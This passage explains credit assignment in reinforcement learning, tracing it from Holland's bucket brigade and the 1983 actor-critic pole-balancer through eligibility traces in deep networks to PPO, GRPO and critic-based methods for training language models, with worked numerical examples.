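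John Holland's bucket brigade, published in 1986, assigns credit by cause instead. It trains a system of if-then rules, each with a numerical strength. Rules that match the current situation bid for the chance to act, and stronger rules bid more. A winning rule transfers strength equal to its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it, and the last rule in a chain receives a reward from the environment.

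Suppose every bid in the bucket brigade is a tenth of the rule's strength. A rule with a strength of 50 loses 5 when it acts, then gains 8 from the rule it triggers, which has a strength of 80. Its strength rises by 3, a tenth of the difference between the two strengths. Sutton pointed out that this is very similar to TD(0), with strengths in place of values. Unlike in TD(0), a rule that was active at the same time but triggered nothing gains nothing. The bucket brigade is also slow, like TD(0), because a payoff moves back one rule at a time. Sutton left open which approach was better.

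An ordinary trace covers only the states that the learner visited in the current episode. In 2021, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues proposed expected traces, which are learned averages of the traces that usually accompany the current state. If two corridors lead to the same room and the learner finds a reward there, it can update its values for both corridors even if it walked through only one in that episode. This reduces the role of chance, but credit still goes to whatever tends to come before a result, whether or not it was the cause.

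### Traces in deep networks

Most deep reinforcement learning systems don't use traces. They store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, which destroys the order that a trace depends on. The buffer also stabilises learning. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) removed the buffer from several standard methods, so that each method learned from every step once, as it arrived. Across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, the typical result was close to random play, even with the best of 30 settings for each task.

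Their own methods, called Stream-X, combine traces with several stabilising measures, which rescale the inputs and rewards, normalise the signals inside the network, and limit how far any weight can move in one update. With one fixed setting per algorithm, Stream-X often matched methods that use a buffer. One version learned the video game Pong from the screen image on a microcontroller with 512 KB of memory, where a buffer of a million small images would have needed about 1 GB. Over a run of 500,000 steps, its win rate rose from about 45% in the first 50,000 steps to about 97% in the last 50,000.

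Traces were only part of the reason. When Elsayed and colleagues removed them, results on the Atari game Frostbite became much worse, but removing the rescaling of inputs or rewards also made them much worse. On another game, Enduro, the learner did about as well without traces.

A second line of work deals with the divergence that bootstrapping can cause in neural networks. Gradient TD methods prevent it in simpler settings by accounting for the way each update also moves its own target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) extended these methods to λ-returns in deep networks. The trace-based version did significantly better than Stream-X's Q-learning method in every game of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. A forward-view version, built into PPO, a widely used method that learns from short stretches of stored experience,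 clearly beat ordinary PPO on two simulated robot tasks and was comparable on two others.

Part of that advantage may have come from how the methods set their step sizes. Deep networks usually train with an optimiser such as Adam, which gives each weight its own changing step size. In *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy and White (2026) proved that changing step sizes break the equivalence between the forward and backward views if the learner multiplies the whole trace by the latest step size. Suppose the step size is 0.1 when the learner visits a state and 0.2 when the error arrives. The forward view uses 0.1 for that state, while the usual trace update uses 0.2. The solution is to include each step size in the trace at the time of the visit.

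Adam can't do this exactly, because in the forward view its step size depends on errors that haven't happened yet. Elelimy and White therefore designed an optimiser whose step sizes depend only on how sensitive the predictions are to each weight. Trace-based Q-learning with this optimiser beat the Stream-X version in all five MinAtar games. It did better than DQN, a standard method with a replay buffer, in one game, about the same in two and worse in two.

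Their method also matched or beat PPO on most of seven simulated robot tasks. The version without the gradient correction did at least as well as the version with it, so Elelimy and White suggest that better step sizes may have closed the earlier gap. They used λ = 0.8 for all the trace-based methods. At that setting a trace falls to about a tenth of its size within ten steps, so credit over longer delays had to come mostly from bootstrapping.

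*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another way to set step sizes. The algorithm sets how much a prediction should change, then calculates the step size that would produce roughly that change. Combined with traces, this often performed about as well as methods with a replay buffer.

When the learner can't see the full state, a recurrent network can carry information forward from earlier observations. Its current prediction then depends on how it processed those observations, which an ordinary trace doesn't take into account. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) combines traces with a running calculation of how each weight has affected the network's memory. This method assigned credit over longer delays than streaming methods that looked only one step back, and was competitive with PPO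 on five memory tasks.

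## The actor and the critic

A pole-balancer has to decide which way to push, even if it predicts failure perfectly. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) called the actor, which chooses the push, the associative search element, and the critic, which predicts failure, the adaptive critic element. Both learn at the same time, from changes in the critic's prediction.

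### The 1983 pole-balancer

The learner pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force at every step. The 1983 system divided the cart's position into three ranges, its speed into three, the pole's angle into six and its angular speed into three, which gives 162 combinations, or boxes. The learner's only input is the current box, so it has 162 left-or-right decisions to learn.

The boxes came from Michie and Chambers, whose 1968 program was called BOXES. Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, describe a simple version of it. Each box stores a direction and, when an attempt fails, the time between entering the box and the failure. The program then tries the other direction and keeps whichever one postponed failure longer. This is a Monte Carlo approach, and it learns only when the pole falls, so it learns less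 often as it gets better at balancing.

The actor and critic can learn at every step. The critic stores a number, v, for each box, which is its prediction of the discounted failure signal. The prediction is near 0 in a safe box and near −1 in a box where failure is imminent. If p(t) is the prediction for the current box and r(t) is −1 at failure and 0 otherwise, the training signal is

r̂(t) = r(t) + γp(t) − p(t−1).

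This is the TD error in older notation, with p(t) set to 0 on failure. The actor stores a weight, w, for each box. It adds a little random noise to the weight and pushes right if the result is zero or more, and left otherwise. For every box i, the two components learn by the rules

w_i ← w_i + αr̂e_i

v_i ← v_i + βr̂x̄_i

where e_i and x̄_i are eligibility traces. The critic's trace, x̄_i, records how recently the learner was in the box. The actor's trace, e_i, also records what it did there, with a plus sign for a right push and a minus sign for a left one. At each step the actor's trace keeps 0.9 of its old value and gains 0.1 for the current box, while the critic's keeps 0.8 and gains 0.2. The other settings were γ = 0.95, α = 1,000, β = 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

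Suppose the learner enters a box with a prediction of −0.3, pushes right, and lands in a box with a prediction of −0.6. The pole is still up, so r = 0 and r̂ = 0.95 × (−0.6) + 0.3 = −0.27. The critic's trace for the first box is 0.2, so its prediction falls by 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.027, to −0.327. The actor's trace is +0.1, so its weight changes by 1,000 × (−0.27) × 0.1 = −27, which makes a left push more likely next time. If the learner had pushed left, the trace would have been −0.1 and the weight would have risen by 27. Weights of this size are much larger than the noise, so the noise determines the push mainly in boxes the learner has hardly visited.

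A move from a dangerous box to a safer one gives a positive r̂, even though the task never gives a positive reward. The critic also reduces the blame for a failure that was already likely. If the prediction before the last push was −0.8, the failure produces an r̂ of −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, because earlier pushes have already received most of the blame. Barto describes the division of labour in terms of time, with the actor working only to increase the next r̂. This also serves the long-term aim, because r̂ contains a prediction of everything that follows.

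In the Massachusetts group's simulations, BOXES balanced the pole for about 4,000 steps on average after about 100 attempts. The actor and critic could balance it for more than 60,000 steps before the end of the hundredth attempt. Michie and Chambers had reached 72,000 steps with their own program, but only after 600 attempts.

Politis and Licata rebuilt the system the same year at a radar laboratory in Michigan and found an error in the original program. Once they corrected it, the pole hit its limit within a single step, so the system could not learn. They made the pole 10 metres long instead of 0.25, which slowed its fall, and the learner then passed 10,000 steps during its 28th attempt. They confirmed the learning rules, but on a pole that was easier to balance than the original.

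By then the learner had visited only 78 of the 162 boxes, and it kept the pole up by cycling through a few of them. Its success depended on how often it could act. With 0.025 or 0.05 seconds between pushes it learned within about 30 attempts, at 0.15 seconds it learned slowly, and at 0.2 seconds it did not learn. The original settings worked best at 0.025 seconds, but at 0.1 seconds a discount factor γ of 0.85 worked better. γ applies once per step, and each step now covered four times as much time.

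In *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto tested whether the system could reuse what it had learned. They used a one-metre pole and fifty pushes a second, and counted how many times the system failed before it went 10,000 steps, or about 3.3 minutes, without failing.

| Final task | Failures when learning it from scratch | Failures when learning easier versions first |
|---|---|---|
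| Pole ten times heavier | 86 | 68 + 20 = 88 |
| Pole two-thirds as long and heavy | 119 | 67 + 6 = 73 |
| Track of 2 metres instead of 4.8 | more than 250 | 64 + 4 + 9 + 5 = 82 |

For the short pole and the short track, training on the easier tasks first reduced the total training needed. With the heavy pole, it helped only if the learner had already done the earlier training for another reason, so that it didn't count toward the total. Selfridge and colleagues also added a penalty for holding the pole within one degree of vertical, a tenth as large as the penalty for failure. The learner's time in that range fell from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty reduced it further but led to more failures, since the penalty for failure was then relatively smaller.

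A later comparison was less favourable. In *On Reinforcement Learning of Control Actions in Noisy and Non-Markovian Domains*, Pendrith ran Sutton's own code against BOXES, Q-learning and two new methods while adding random disturbances to the cart and pole. The actor and critic's learning speed varied chaotically, and more so as the noise increased. Pendrith kept the settings supplied with the code, so better tuning might have helped.

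### What the thesis added

The 1983 paper showed that one combination of parts worked on one task. In his thesis, Sutton compared a range of learners, including BOXES, a version of Samuel's method and several new algorithms. He started with simple choices between two actions and worked up to pole balancing, so that he could study each difficulty separately before combining them.

One difficulty was unbalanced reward. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, and each success strengthens the action that preceded it. Both actions grow stronger, and the worse one can get ahead through early luck. Sutton found that learning improved substantially when the learner compared each reward with the reward it expected. When reward was delayed, it also helped substantially to use a learned prediction, like the critic's, in place of the reward.

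The thesis version of the critic is called the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, a name later writers also use for the 1983 system. Unlike the 1983 critic, it computes both predictions with the same weights. Suppose the cart stays in one box while an update lowers that box's prediction from −0.3 to −0.327. The 1983 rule gives r̂ = 0.95 × (−0.327) + 0.3 = −0.011, a small punishment. The Adaptive Heuristic Critic uses −0.327 for both predictions, which gives r̂ = 0.95 × (−0.327) + 0.327 = +0.016, a small reward.

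With one number per box, the effect is minor. It matters more when boxes share weights, because any update can then shift the prediction for the next state.

### Learning without boxes

The 162 boxes gave the learner a lot of help, because the designers had already grouped together states that call for the same push. Anderson's dissertation, *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (1986), replaced the boxes with neural networks that learned their own features. He trained the networks with backpropagation and the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, and also applied the method to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

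Anderson (1987) reports the pole-balancing results in detail in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*. The actor and critic received the four rescaled measurements directly, plus a constant. In one version, each was a single layer that computed a weighted sum of these inputs, and the other version added a layer of five units between the inputs and the output. Anderson tried about 30 parameter settings, then ran the best one for each version ten times for 500,000 steps per run.

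| Learner | Failures per run | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random pushes | about 40,000 | about 12 |
| One layer | 27,000 | about 16, at the end |
| Two layers | 8,000 | about 120,000, at the end |

The single layer failed because its critic couldn't represent how safe a state is. A weighted sum is enough to choose good pushes, but a pole is in danger when it leans far to either side and safe when it is upright, so the value has to rise and then fall as the angle increases from far left to far right. A weighted sum can only rise or only fall. The two-layer critic learned a feature that responded when the pole was falling to the right, and used it to form a ridge of high values between the two dangerous regions.

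Anderson's two-layer system learned slowly, improving little over the first 5,000 attempts or so while it developed useful features. The system with ready-made boxes typically needed about 70 attempts to reach 10,000 steps, although it started each attempt with the pole upright, while Anderson's started from random states.

Anderson's actor also used a better learning rule than the 1983 one. It chose to push right with a probability, p, and changed its output weights in proportion to

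r̂(q − p)x,

where q is 1 for a right push and 0 for a left one, and x is the input. If p = 0.9, a right push gives a factor of 0.1 and a left push gives −0.9, so a rare action changes the weights nine times as much as a common one. Sutton had found in the thesis that this factor helped a learner tell similar inputs apart.

### The modern update

The factor q − p turns out to be a special case of a general rule. In the textbook, the actor's policy, π, gives a probability for each action and depends on adjustable weights, θ. After each step, the weights change by

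θ ← θ + αδ_t ∇log π(A_t | S_t, θ).

Moving the weights along the gradient, ∇log π, makes the chosen action more likely. A positive TD error moves them in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. For a choice between two actions like Anderson's, the gradient for the output weights is exactly (q − p)x. The logarithm is used because ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π. A common action gets more updates because the actor chooses it more often, and dividing by its probability cancels that advantage. If eligibility traces are used, the actor and the critic keep separate ones, as in 1983.

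REINFORCE, a Monte Carlo method, uses this rule without bootstrapping by replacing δ_t with the return G_t. Its updates are noisy, but subtracting a baseline, usually the state's value, from G_t reduces the noise. For example, if two equally likely actions have returns of 101 and 99 and the input is 1, then without a baseline the first action changes the weight by 101 × 0.5 = 50.5 and the second by 99 × (−0.5) = −49.5, in units of the step size. The average update is 0.5 in favour of the better action, but the individual updates are about a hundred times larger. With a baseline of 100, both updates are 0.5.

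Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the action. The probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. The baseline multiplies all of these gradients equally, so it adds zero to the average update.

Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for a value function used for bootstrapping. In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, they therefore don't count REINFORCE with a baseline as an actor-critic method, even though it learns both a policy and a value function. A wrong baseline makes learning noisier but leaves its average direction correct, whereas a wrong critic can mislead the actor, because the TD error includes the critic's estimate for the next state. For example, if the critic overrates the state that a bad push leads to, the actor learns to make that push.

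### Generalized advantage estimation and PPO

In practice a learner doesn't have to choose one or the other. John Schulman and colleagues introduced generalized advantage estimation in 2015, which replaces the single TD error in the actor's update with a fading sum:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Â_t estimates the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. The sum is the λ-return minus V(S_t), so this is the forward view of TD(λ) applied to the actor. At λ = 1, it is the actual return minus V(S_t), and the critic is only a baseline. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a drop of 0.5 in the predicted return adds −0.5 to the advantage estimate for the action that caused it and about −0.44 to the estimate for the action two steps earlier.

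Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, usually relies on this estimate. The learner collects a batch of experience, computes Â_t for every action in it, then trains on the same data several times. Reusing data is risky because the policy changes during training while the advantages describe the old policy. PPO therefore removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%. If an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.5, the learner gains nothing by raising it above 0.6 before collecting new data.

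### Language models with and without a critic

PPO became a standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually comes once, at the end. In mathematics, the reward may be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The problem has the same form as pole balancing, with thousands of tokens in place of 200 pushes.

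The critic is expensive here, because it is often a second network about as large as the language model. It is also hard to train, since it must judge a half-finished answer from a single reward at the end. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao and colleagues removed it. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

Â_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

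If one of four answers is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the other three get −0.58. The group average replaces the critic as the baseline, which is possible because a language model can attempt the same question any number of times.

The basic version of GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, a return to learning without temporal credit assignment within the answer. If a correct answer includes a blunder and a recovery, training reinforces the blunder too. The effects of useless steps should average out over many samples, but this takes more data as answers get longer. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong provides no training signal.

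Kazemnejad and colleagues gave evidence against the learned critic in *VinePPO* (2024). When they used it to rank alternative next steps in a mathematical solution, it did barely better than chance. They replaced it with a Monte Carlo estimate. Text can be restarted from any point, so they had the model finish each partial solution several times and averaged the results. This method passed ordinary PPO's best performance on two sets of mathematics problems with up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less computing time, even with the extra sampling. The critic's inaccuracy was the problem in these tests, since better values for the intermediate steps clearly helped.

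Two papers from 2025 argue that the critic's failures can be fixed. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan and colleagues traced PPO's poor results on long chains of reasoning to two causes. The critic usually starts as a copy of a model trained to score finished answers, so its first values for unfinished ones are biased. And with the usual λ of 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away is weighted by only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the critic learns little about the early tokens. To fix these problems, they trained the critic before the actor started learning, and used λ = 1 for the critic's targets while keeping a lower λ for the actor.

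In *VAPO*, Yue and colleagues built on this and scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, with a 32-billion-parameter model. DAPO, an improved form of GRPO that has no critic, had scored 50 from the same starting model, and plain PPO scored 5. VAPO's score fell to 11 without the critic's advance training and to 33 without the separate values of λ. A good critic can evidently beat a group average on such problems, but a poorly prepared one is much worse than none. VAPO also included other changes to the training, so the critic doesn't account for all of the ten-point lead over DAPO.

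Credit assignment is harder still when a language model acts as an agent, taking many separate actions before receiving feedback on whether it succeeded. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng et al., 2025) proposed a way to judge single actions without a critic. Several attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same web page. In addition to comparing whole attempts, the method compares the actions taken from that state by what followed them. Its success rates were more than 12 percentage points higher than GRPO's on simulated household tasks and more than 9 points higher on a simulated shopping site. Comparing actions this way requires states that recur exactly, as the 162 boxes did. If every attempt leads to new states, judging single actions requires sampling more continuations or training a critic that generalises.
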